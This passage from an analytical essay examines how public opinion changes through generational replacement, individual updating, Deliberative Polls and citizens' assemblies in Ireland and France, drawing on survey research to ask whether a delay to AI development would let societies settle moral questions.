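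For each question and country, they fitted two models. The first predicts a person's answer from their year of birth alone. The second adds the year of the survey and lets each birth cohort follow its own trend. Their measure, τ (tau), is the variance the first model explains divided by the variance the second explains. A τ close to 1 means that knowing the survey year barely improves the prediction, as we would expect if cohorts differed but never changed.

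They tried the measure on three invented societies. τ was 0.98 when cohorts differed and did not change, 0.72 when cohorts differed and all shifted together, and 0.07 when cohorts started out the same and shifted together. The second case shows that a wide and lasting gap between generations pushes τ up even when a good deal of the recent movement comes from people changing their minds, so a high τ needs careful reading.

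To measure how sensitive each topic was, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked 802 people online how hard most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the most sensitive topics in most of the countries. Swedes also named race and immigration, and Argentines named corruption. The researchers found no clear link between a topic's sensitivity and how much opinion on it had changed. But cohort replacement accounted for more of the change on sensitive topics than on others. A topic one standard deviation more sensitive had a predicted τ about 0.15 higher, a modest effect that was in the same direction in all eight countries.

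They offer two explanations. People may be unwilling to reconsider their views on sensitive topics because those views are central to how they see the world. Or they may avoid discussing these topics, and so never find out what others think or hear a reason to reconsider. We can't tell from the survey data which is right. If avoidance is the cause, organised discussion might achieve something that ordinary social life doesn't. If unwillingness is the cause, more time to talk would help less, and least of all on questions about life and death, which are close to the ones a decision about humanity's future would raise.

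### The fast exception

Since 1973, General Social Survey interviewers have asked Americans about "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex". In the first year, 1,053 of 1,504 people called such relations always wrong and 159 called them not wrong at all, according to the survey's *homosex* table of raw answers. Demo Memo's *Not Wrong at All* (2022) gives the percentages since then.

| Year | Not wrong at all | Always wrong |
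|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 11% | 73% |
| 1980 | 14% | 74% |
| 1990 | 13% | 76% |
| 2000 | 29% | 59% |
| 2010 | 43% | 46% |
| 2021 | 61% | 27% |

Americans' acceptance of homosexuality barely changed between 1973 and 1990, although gay Americans campaigned throughout. It then rose by 48 points over the next 31 years. If a delay had run from 1973 to 1990, observers at its end might reasonably have concluded that the question was settled.

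Replacement alone could hardly have produced this rise. At 1.7 percent a year, about 53 percent of adults were new by 2021, so the entrants would have had to be 91 points more accepting than the leavers. If the gap was a more plausible 60 points, replacement accounts for 32 points of the rise, and the people who were adults throughout must have moved by about 35 points to produce the rest. The formula also overstates the effect of replacement over such a long period, because it counts someone who turned 18 in 1991 and changed their mind in 2010 as an entrant with the new view, not as a person who reconsidered.

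The panels confirm that many individuals changed their views. All six GSS questions on gay rights showed updating between 2006 and 2014, and those on same-sex marriage and civil liberties for gay people showed the most in their categories. Support for legal marijuana grew in the same period, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on that question and attribute the growth mainly to cohort replacement. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey used the World Values Survey's question on whether homosexuality is justifiable and obtained a τ of about 0.67 for the United States. In Sweden, they found that differences between cohorts and change within them contributed about equally.

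Kiley and Vaisey think gay rights moved quickly because the issue was so prominent. Politicians changed their positions in public, activists kept up the pressure, and people could hardly avoid having an opinion. Only a few issues can get that much attention at once, so only a few can change that quickly at the same time. If a delay is intended to clarify many moral questions at once, we should therefore expect opinion on most of them to change only as fast as younger generations replace older ones, and perhaps one or two to move as quickly as gay rights did.

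### The retreat since 2022

Support for legal same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, then slipped to 65 percent by May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell further, from 71 to 62 percent, with most of the drop in a single year. Catholic News Agency reported that support for same-sex marriage also slipped in a separate series by the Public Religion Research Institute, from 69 percent in 2022 to 67 percent in 2023, the first fall in that series since 2015.

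Cohort replacement can't explain the whole fall in moral acceptance of gay relations. About 7 percent of adults are replaced in four years. Even if everyone who died had accepted gay relations and no new adult did, acceptance would have fallen by only 7 points, but it fell by 9. Unless Gallup's samples were unusually unrepresentative, some people who once accepted gay relations no longer do.

Most of the decline is among Republicans. Their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent now, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 percent. Gallup found that over the previous decades Republican support had averaged about 30 points below Democratic support but had risen along with it. The gap is now 50 points. Some of this may reflect people changing their party instead of their view of marriage. Party identification was one of the attachments most open to lasting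 change in Kiley and Vaisey's panels, and a party that loses its more liberal members will be less liberal on average even if nobody reconsiders. Switching parties can't explain the fall in national support, though.

Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, find a similar reversal among visitors to Project Implicit, a website where people test their own biases. Their sample includes 2.5 million Americans from 2021 to 2024, but the visitors choose to take part, and they are younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. From 2007 to 2020, visitors' stated preference for straight over gay people shrank steadily, as did the preference that researchers infer from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Under forecasts from those years, the stated preference would have disappeared by the end of 2024, but both measures instead rose by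 about a tenth.

That sounds more dramatic than it was, because the average bias was already small. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average stated preference was about 0.08 at both ends of the period, and nearly all the monthly results stayed inside the forecast's wide 95 percent range. The overall trend stalled rather than reversed. The average also hides movement in opposite directions. Conservatives' stated preference for straight people rose from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals moved slightly further the other way.

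Younger visitors changed more than older ones. Visitors under 20 leaned slightly towards gay people in 2021, at −0.17, and were almost neutral by 2024, at −0.01. Visitors over 40 barely changed, from 0.24 to 0.27. The gap between the two age groups shrank by about a third. Cohort replacement depends on this gap, so if today's teenagers keep their views, it will raise acceptance more slowly than it has until now.

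The retreat has undone only about a seventh of the rise in support for same-sex marriage, and nobody knows whether it will last. Still, it suggests that faster change is easier to reverse. A society can change much faster when living people revise their opinions, but those people can change their minds again. Change through generational replacement is slow but hard to undo, because the people who held the old view have died.

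### Whether countries are converging

If the decision at the end of a delay needs agreement among many countries, it matters whether their values are growing more alike. Modernisation theorists expected values to converge. In the best-known version of their theory, by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, people who grow up with prosperity and security come to value self-expression over obedience, so countries should converge on tolerant, individualist values as they become rich.

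The evidence MacAskill cited against convergence comes from an analysis of World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Hanson goes through the results in Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift*. The researchers took 40 questions asked in all seven rounds of the survey. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer in each round and measured how widely these averages were spread.

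Variation between countries grew for 27 of the 40 values, and it grew most on personal freedom and family life. From the first survey round to the last, it rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. High-income Western countries moved a long way towards tolerance and self-expression, while average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

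On some questions, countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent when interviewers first asked to 18 percent in the most recent round. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32 percent to 49 percent.

Part of the 141 percent rise could come from adding more varied societies, because the early rounds covered few countries and the later ones many more. The researchers checked this with 33 countries that had taken part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly after that. The divergence was therefore real, though the average trend across all 40 values was small.

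Divergence between countries, like divergence within a single society, could also be a stage on the way to convergence. Suppose opinion in two countries follows the same S-shaped curve, with one country 30 years behind the other. If the steepest stretch of the curve takes about 40 years, the gap might be 11 points in year 20, 64 points in year 55 and 11 points again in year 90. Researchers who stopped in year 55 would report strong divergence, even though opinion in both countries was moving toward the same level.

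Canada and Hong Kong fit this picture fairly well. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap widened by half, but Hong Kong ended close to where Canada had started. Pakistan doesn't fit at all, because Pakistanis' views of obedience moved away from Australians', and neither do the many Asian and African countries whose averages hardly changed in four decades. These countries would probably not catch up with a Western trend during a delay of ten or even thirty years, whether or not they should.

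Wealth hasn't had the uniform effect that modernisation theory predicts. Richer countries had more distinctive values within Europe, but the researchers found no such link within Asia or Africa. Defenders of the theory can reply that wealth changes the people who grow up with it, so its effects take a generation to appear. If a country became rich in 1990 and only those born afterwards acquired new values, the first of them turned 18 in 2008, and by 2022 they made up about a quarter of its adults. If the defenders are right, the survey ended too soon, and a delay would need to last several decades before newly rich countries show what they will come to value.

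While values diverged worldwide, they became more alike within regions. Geographic closeness was a weak predictor of similar values in the first round and about twice as strong in the last. Countries that shared a religion also tended to share values. Regional blocs that each agreed internally might strike bargains more easily than 190 countries with separate outlooks, but the world would be no nearer to a single view. The World Values Survey dates its eighth round to 2024–2026, so researchers should soon be able to test whether divergence has stopped.

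In *Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?*, Kotschy and Sunde (2024) report a more hopeful result for a different set of traits: patience, willingness to take risks, trust, and a combined measure of altruism and readiness to return favours or punish unkindness. Using data on more than 450,000 people in 118 countries and territories, they compared the average traits of people born in the same period in each pair of countries, after correcting for age. The differences between countries were smaller among people born later. This held for pairs of rich countries, pairs of poor ones and mixed pairs.

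The two results are compatible, because Kotschy and Sunde deliberately left out attitudes and values of the kind that had diverged. People can become more alike in patience and generosity while disagreeing more about divorce. Kotschy and Sunde also compared generations, whereas the other researchers compared whole populations at different dates. If later generations are more alike, whole populations should gradually become more alike as those generations replace earlier ones. The age correction is the weak point, because one of their two data sets comes from a single year, so they could not use it to observe how people's patience or trust changes as they grow older. Greater similarity in trust and generosity might still make it easier for countries to negotiate a delay and keep to it, even if they never agreed on its purpose.

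Hanson is mildly encouraged that values in other regions have not followed those of the rich West. He worries about *cultural drift*, in which a society's values change without any pressure to remove the harmful ones. When many separate cultures competed, those with damaging norms tended to fail, and others could learn from the failure. With a few large cultures that rarely fail, this selection is weak, and a worldwide mistake could go uncorrected for a long time. But he thinks there is still far too little diversity, and he expects that the world's elites are closer to the Western trend and that everyone else will eventually follow them.

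Hanson's post offers no data on elites, and the survey can't supply any because it sampled ordinary citizens. One reader asked what outcome the present diversity was too low for, a fair challenge, since survival, growth and justice might each require a different amount. Hanson's worry also conflicts with the usual hope for a delay, that societies would use it to talk their way to a common view. If Hanson is right, they would then lose the chance to see which of their values worked. They would do better to stay different and watch one another, much as MacAskill proposed in his 2022 book.

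## Experiments in which citizens deliberate

Most adults' moral and political views barely change in an ordinary decade, but most people also rarely discuss them with anyone who disagrees. Since the 1990s, researchers have brought random samples of citizens together to see what happens when they do. Someone who favors delay would hope that participants change their minds, given time and good information, and then keep their new views.

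### How a Deliberative Poll works

The *Deliberative Poll*, which the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin developed, is designed so that researchers can measure each participant's opinions before and after discussion. As Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, it works like this:

1. Organisers prepare a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee whose members disagree about the topics checks it for balance and accuracy.
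2. A polling firm draws a random sample of the population and asks for people's opinions before they have seen any of the material.
3. Those who agree to take part read the briefing and meet, usually for a long weekend. Organisers assign them at random to small groups, whose moderators must not hint at their own views.
4. Each group discusses the arguments and agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Group discussions and panels alternate.
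5. Participants answer the original questions again, in confidence.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions.

Participants don't vote or try to reach a joint decision, whereas members of a citizens' assembly have to make recommendations together, which gives them a reason to go along with the majority. The briefing and discussion together seem to change opinions more than the briefing alone. When researchers at earlier polls gave some people only the information, those people's opinions changed little or not at all.

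### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room, while a control group of 844 stayed at home. Both groups rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans had chosen the other, and most other members of each party who had an opinion leaned towards their own party's end.

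Some of the largest shifts were these:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
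| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

Among the participants who deliberated, the two parties' average ratings came closer together on 22 of the 26 polarised proposals, but significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised ones. Deliberation therefore reduced party differences mainly where they had been widest. Some narrowing would be likely in any repeat survey, since a person who answers 0 or 10 can only move towards the middle, but the control group's ratings hardly changed, which suggests that this effect explains little of the narrowing.

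Participants also felt more warmly toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), from the educational website PolicyEd, highlights a larger change among the Republicans with the strongest views, whose rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. Fishkin and colleagues had only ten people in that group, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Among the 38 Democrats with the strongest views, the rating of Republicans rose from 8 to 24.

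### What remained after a year

The researchers questioned both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event, and twice more around the presidential election that November. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores had changed considerably over the weekend, but by July they had mostly returned to their starting point. A small difference remained, but when the researchers allowed for movement in the control group, the long-term effects seemed to "wash out". The warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

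This return to earlier views is roughly what Kiley and Vaisey's model of settled dispositions predicts. The experiment was a hard test of lasting change, though, because participants then lived through a pandemic and an unusually bitter election campaign.

The effect on political engagement lasted longer. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their knowledge of this had not risen by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it afterwards.

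The largest difference was in how people planned to vote. In October 2020 Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. About 91 percent of participants intended to vote, compared with 86 percent of the control group. Reports after the election were similar, and the main results held when the researchers included only people whose votes they could verify.

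Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", but their analysis explains only part of it. They estimate that moving left during the weekend raised a participant's chance of planning to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points. If all of that gain came from Trump supporters, it would widen Biden's lead by 4 points, while the gap between the two groups was 24 points. Attention to the campaign, political knowledge and confidence in one's opinions helped explain whether people intended to vote, but not whom they chose.

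People who attended may also have differed from the control group in ways that nobody measured. The researchers reply that the two groups began with similar views of people who disagreed with them and did equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions. The groups also judged the government's handling of the pandemic similarly after the researchers adjusted for their earlier policy views. These checks make the simplest alternative explanations less likely, but a 24-point gap from one weekend still needs replication.

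Policy views predicted votes better among participants than in the control group, so deliberation may have helped people act on views they already held. If the effect is real, a delay used for deliberation could improve a society's decisions even if nobody's values changed permanently.

### Two shorter follow-ups

Organisers of later events found more lasting change, but they also went back to participants sooner. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab questioned more than 500 people for its *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform, about three months after they had deliberated online. The last column of this table gives the share of the original change that remained.

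| Position | Before | End of event | Three months later | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% | 92% | 85% | 59% |
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
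| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Make chief election officials non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |

The four largest changes had each shrunk by roughly half. The lab's summary also covers only the changes in opinion on policy that still differed significantly from the control group's, so it would omit any proposal on which opinion had fully reverted.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of 2019. Suppose a 15-point shift shrinks to 53 percent of its size every three months. About 8 points would remain after three months, 2 after ten months and 1 after a year. A survey of 500 people could easily detect the 8 points but would probably miss the 2. The fading might instead have stopped after three months, which would leave a substantial lasting change. Only a later survey of the same people could show which happened.

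In July 2024, the event brought together 430 first-time voters. Support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 62 to 48 percent, and support for restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions who are no longer in prison rose from 61 to 80 percent. These percentages come from *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024), an announcement by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab. The lab surveyed participants once before that November's election and once after it. In a conference abstract, *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu reports "some persistent opinion changes" and continued civic engagement. The abstract gives no figures, so it cannot show whether young voters kept more of their new views than older ones.

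At a webinar on an event about climate policy, someone asked whether people return to their old opinions when they go back to their bubbles. The organisers answered, "They do what you say to some degree" (Stanford University, *America in One Room Climate and Energy*).

### Convergence, divergence and changing places

America in One Room brought two parties closer together on questions that divided them, but deliberation does not always reduce disagreement. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines two online Deliberative Polls held with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The 2022 poll, on the virtual world Meta calls the Metaverse, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 in four countries. Both had large control groups.

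The researchers used three measures. *Variance* is how widely opinions are spread. *Stance softening* is how far people with unusually high or low ratings move back towards the average. *Opinion mixing* is how much people's positions change relative to one another, which neither the average nor the variance shows.

They measured mixing with Kendall's τ (tau), the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 3, 5 and 7, their opinions have converged, but every pair has kept its order, so τ is 1. If they end at 5, 2 and 8, the spread is unchanged, but Ana and Ben have swapped. The other two pairs have kept their order, so τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

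| Measure | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ (lower means more mixing) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Stance softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

All figures except the counts of questions are medians. People who answered the survey twice without deliberating converged slightly on nearly every question. Those who deliberated converged on most questions, but in 2022 they moved further apart on 28 of 71. A period of public debate would therefore probably sharpen disagreement on some questions, even if it produced agreement on others.

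Deliberation increased mixing on almost every question, and Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting together towards the average. The increase was small. In 2022, about 38 percent of pairs swapped places (τ = 0.248), compared with 35 percent in the control group. Most of the reshuffling would have happened without deliberation, because people answer the same question differently on different days. The same inconsistency accounts for most of the stance softening. If everyone answered at random both times, the softening measure would be about 0.71.

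At a third event, held with American colleges in 2021, the team could link opinions to what people had said. An AI model rated 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions. Groups that expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it, including members who had stayed silent. New ideas made no clear difference, but the link was stronger when speakers justified their positions, which here meant giving examples or anecdotes. This fits the canvassing experiments, in which personal stories worked better than argument alone. But the event had no control group, and people who had already changed their minds after reading the briefing may just have said so in the discussions.

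### Whether groups distort opinion

Critics of deliberation worry that people in groups give in to social pressure. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues tested three versions of this worry in 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants. They looked at 2,601 cases, each of one small group discussing one issue.

*Homogenisation* means that a group's opinions become less varied. This happened in about 60 percent of cases, but the average standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Polarisation*, in this study, means that a group moves further towards the extreme it already leaned to. This happened in 45 percent of cases, so moderation was slightly more common. *Domination* means that a group moves towards the initial views of its male, richer or better-educated members. This happened in 45 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the kind of advantage.

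The average participant's answer moved by a fifth of the scale, so these results are not due to people keeping their original views. The results are good evidence that well-run groups don't routinely bully their members into agreement. Luskin and colleagues also regard them as a sign that people were weighing the merits of each proposal. That inference is weaker, because groups would also have moved towards an extreme about as often as away from it if participants had changed their answers at random.

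The findings may not carry over to ordinary debate during a delay, because Deliberative Polls mix people at random, give them balanced information and keep their final answers secret. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation in many settings. About half of the papers reported that deliberation increased polarisation, and half that it reduced it.

### Agreement about the shape of a question

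Deliberation can make a decision easier even when people still want different things. For example, three voters might be choosing between no delay to AI, a short delay and a long one.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Short | Long |
| B | Short | Long | None |
| C | Long | None | Short |

A and C prefer no delay to a short one. A and B prefer a short delay to a long one. But B and C prefer a long delay to none, so whichever option wins, two of the three voters would rather have another. This is a *majority cycle*, and whoever sets the order of the votes determines the outcome.

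C's ranking causes the problem. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. If the line runs from no delay to a long one, A and B fit this pattern, but C prefers both ends to the middle, perhaps because a short delay seems to have all the drawbacks and none of the benefits. If discussion persuades C that a short delay is better than none, C's order becomes long, short, none. A short delay then beats each alternative by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their first choice.

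In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) compared people's rankings before and after Deliberative Polls and found that the rankings moved closer to single-peakedness. The change was larger among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and greater agreement alone did not explain it. It was also larger on issues that had received little public attention, which makes the finding less useful for a delay that ends in a heavily publicised decision. Organisers might do better to hold discussions early, before the parties have taken sides.

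### Policies, volunteers and organisers

The case for delay concerns values, but most of these experiments measure opinions on policies. A Republican who stops wanting to send undocumented immigrants home may have learned something about the economy or immigrants' lives without changing their values. Luskin and colleagues define a person's ideal opinion on a policy as the one that would best fit that person's own values and interests, given unlimited information and thought. Moving closer to that ideal would be valuable, but it would not show whether the person's values were right.

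A few events have come closer to moral questions. Researchers have used Deliberative Polls to study opinion on policies towards the Roma in Bulgaria and Aboriginal people in Australia. After one in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. In July 2026, 400 first-time voters in Washington discussed AI among other topics and completed a profile of their civic values, including how they balanced liberty against equality. The Hoover Institution, a partner in the event, reports that participants understood themselves better afterwards, but it gives no evidence that their values changed. Nobody seems to have run a Deliberative Poll on what a good long-term future would contain.

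Participants are also an imperfect sample of the public. Pollsters invite people at random, but invitees decide whether to come. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that men, young people, less educated people and above all those with little interest in the topic are less likely to attend. Payment and free travel reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. People who refuse to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be the least willing to reconsider their views, in which case the results overstate how much the whole public would change its views.

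The people who organise these events also do much of the research on them. Fishkin and his colleagues ran and evaluated America in One Room, and their partner, the Helena Group Foundation, paid for the follow-up research. Organisers also influence what participants discuss. For the democratic-reform event, they recruited liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*.

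In their defence, the organisers can point to balanced committees, control groups and public data. More than 90 percent of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Opinion there also moved left in four policy areas and right on the economy, which we would not expect if the organisers had simply steered people towards one party. The same team also reported that its participants' policy views had mostly returned to what they had been before. Still, independent researchers should repeat the long follow-ups, because the evidence on lasting change comes from very few events.

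### Making the change last and spread

The main purpose of a Deliberative Poll is to find out what the public would think about an issue after considering it properly. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the poll still serves this purpose if its effects fade when participants return to their usual news and friends, because decision-makers can use the results soon after it ends. This argument is convincing for a single decision. A government facing an irreversible choice about AI could hold a Deliberative Poll shortly beforehand, which would need a delay of months rather than decades.

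The fading of a deliberative poll's effects is a bigger problem for a delay meant to improve a whole society's values, and Fishkin and colleagues accept that it is a challenge for anyone hoping to create a more deliberative society. If each poll's effects disappear within a year, ten annual polls will measure considered opinion ten times, but the tenth group will start roughly where the first one did. Nobody has tested whether repeated deliberation by the same people over several years would have longer-lasting effects.

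If deliberation raises support for a reform by 15 points among participants and doesn't affect anyone else, a third of all adults would have to take part within a few months of one another to raise national support by 5 points. In a country with 60 million adults, that means 20 million people in about 1.5 million groups of 13. Even the 2022 Meta poll had only 6,342 participants, about 3,000 times fewer.

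Participants' return to their earlier views suggests that their friends mostly influenced them, rather than the reverse. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed a national holiday on which the whole country would deliberate before a presidential election. Fewer participants would then go home to friends and family who had not deliberated. The organisers have since turned to online events with an automated moderator, and Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports on one with a one-year follow-up. A delay of a few years would be long enough to try national deliberation, but someone would have to keep organising it until the decision was made.

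## Citizens' assemblies and what became of their proposals

Since 2012, Ireland and France have put several contested moral questions to citizens' assemblies. An assembly makes recommendations, which the government can accept, change or ignore. Tracking those recommendations shows how long a considered view takes to become law.

| Question | Members, without the chair | Time spent deliberating | From last session to decision | Decision |
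|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland | 66 citizens, 33 politicians | One weekend, April 2013 | 25 months | 62% Yes, May 2015 |
| Abortion, Ireland | 99 citizens | Five weekends, November 2016 to April 2017 | 13 months | 66% Yes, May 2018 |
| End of life, France | 184 citizens | 27 days, December 2022 to April 2023 | 39 months | Parliament passed a law, July 2026 |
| Gender equality, Ireland | 99 citizens | January 2020 to April 2021, with a break for the pandemic | 35 months | 68% and 74% No, March 2024 |

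The four decisions came 25, 18, 43 and 50 months after the first session, and most of that time was spent on politics. A one-year delay starting at the first session would have ended before any of the decisions, and a two-year delay would have been long enough for only the abortion vote.

### Same-sex marriage in Ireland

The Irish Labour Party promised same-sex marriage in its 2011 manifesto and then formed a coalition with Fine Gael, which was less keen. The two parties referred the question to a new Constitutional Convention, which parliament set up in July 2012 to consider eight topics. The Convention took up same-sex marriage on 13 April 2013. Members heard from lawyers and from speakers on both sides, including a bishop, adults raised by same-sex couples, and a gay opponent of the change. The next day, 79 members voted to change the constitution, 19 voted against and one had no opinion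 (Convention on the Constitution, 2013).

The government had promised to respond within four months of receiving the convention's report but took five and a half. It published the wording of the amendment in January 2015, and voters approved it that May. The process took 34 months from parliament's resolution to the vote, including the two days the convention spent on marriage.

Public opinion had moved well before that weekend. The campaign group Marriage Equality (2013) cited polls showing support at 51 percent in 2006, 63 percent in 2008 and 75 percent in 2012. The group had commissioned the 2012 poll itself, and the questions may have differed between polls. Campaigners also had financial backing. *The Path to Marriage Equality In Ireland* (Parker, 2017) reports that between 2004 and 2012 the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies spent more than €63 million on human rights in Ireland, including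 the rights of gay people.

Nothing in the polls suggests that the convention raised support further. Four polls published the weekend before the referendum put the Yes vote between 53 and 69 percent (Irish Politics Forum, *What four recent polls say about the marriage equality referendum*, 2015). The result was 62 percent, well below the figure campaigners gave in 2012.

The convention seems to have had more effect on politicians. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) gives the behaviour of Enda Kenny, the prime minister, as the main evidence. Kenny was socially conservative and had refused to give a view on same-sex marriage, but he endorsed the recommendation soon after the convention's vote. The coalition's programme did not commit him to a referendum, so he could easily have let the matter drop. Every party in parliament had members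 at the convention, which made it awkward for the opposition to exploit the issue.

Elkink and colleagues also looked for an effect on voters. In the week after the referendum, they surveyed 1,006 adults and tested their knowledge of the convention. People who knew more were more likely to have voted Yes, even after the researchers allowed for age, class and general attitudes. The researchers conclude that the convention made the wider public more deliberative. But supporters of same-sex marriage had more reason to follow the convention and remember what it recommended, so their support may explain their knowledge.

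Their comparison with a 1992 referendum on abortion suggests a slower cause. Voters who were in their late teens and early twenties in 1992 voted much like other people in their forties in 2015, while those who reached voting age after 1992 were considerably more liberal. This looks like cohort replacement, which had been under way for decades before the convention met.

### Abortion in Ireland

In 1983 two-thirds of Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. Voters began to soften their position in 1992, when they upheld the freedom to travel abroad for an abortion and to obtain information about it. In 2002 they narrowly rejected a further restriction. Pressure for repeal grew after Savita Halappanavar, who had been refused a termination during a miscarriage, died in 2012.

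Parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly in July 2016, this time without politicians among the members. After five weekends, 87 percent of members voted against keeping the clause in full, according to 98FM's *Citizen's Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*, and 56 percent preferred to replace or amend it rather than delete it. The Journal reported that in a further ballot, 57 percent chose to leave the matter to parliament rather than write new rights into the constitution. About two-thirds wanted abortion to be available on request at least in early pregnancy.

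A committee of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, spent the autumn of 2017 considering these proposals and recommended removing the clause (Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report*, 2017). The government instead proposed replacing it with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law, which was closer to what the assembly had asked for. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters approved this change. By the end of the year, parliament had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

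The 2018 result almost exactly reversed the vote of 1983. If about 1.7 percent of adults are new each year, about 60 percent of those who could vote in 2018 had been too young to vote in 1983. Much of the reversal may therefore have come from new voters replacing older ones.

This is nevertheless the best evidence that an assembly can do more than confirm what people already think. In an Irish Times poll of October 2016, shortly before the assembly first met, about three-quarters of voters wanted to repeal the clause. Most of them wanted abortion only in limited circumstances, such as rape, and only about a fifth wanted it to be widely available. In the same newspaper's poll of January 2018, 56 percent said they would vote for a change allowing abortion up to 12 weeks. The two questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Between the polls, a parliamentary committee also held months of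 hearings, and several leading politicians announced that they had changed their minds. The assembly may have prompted these events by recommending more than most politicians had expected, but we can't separate its influence from theirs using these polls.

### The end of life in France

French opinion on assisted dying had been settled for much longer, at least on the simplest question. Ifop's *Le regard des Français sur la fin de vie* (2024) reports how many respondents thought doctors should be allowed to end the lives of people with unbearable and incurable illnesses who ask for it. Support was 88 percent in 2001, 94 percent ten months before the convention, 90 percent two months after it and 92 percent in 2024. A similar question drew 89 percent support in 1987.

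An association that campaigns for assisted dying paid for most of these polls, and the results depend heavily on the wording. SFAP (2021), a French palliative care society, pointed out that the same polling company found only 24 percent support for euthanasia when a group opposed to it commissioned a survey about people's priorities for their own last days. Reynié (2025), in *Les Français n’approuvent pas la proposition de loi visant à légaliser l’euthanasie*, concluded from a December 2025 poll, run by a think tank with Catholic family associations, that the French did not approve of the bill then before parliament. People can support assisted dying in principle but dislike a particular law, or want the right to it even if they would not choose to use it.

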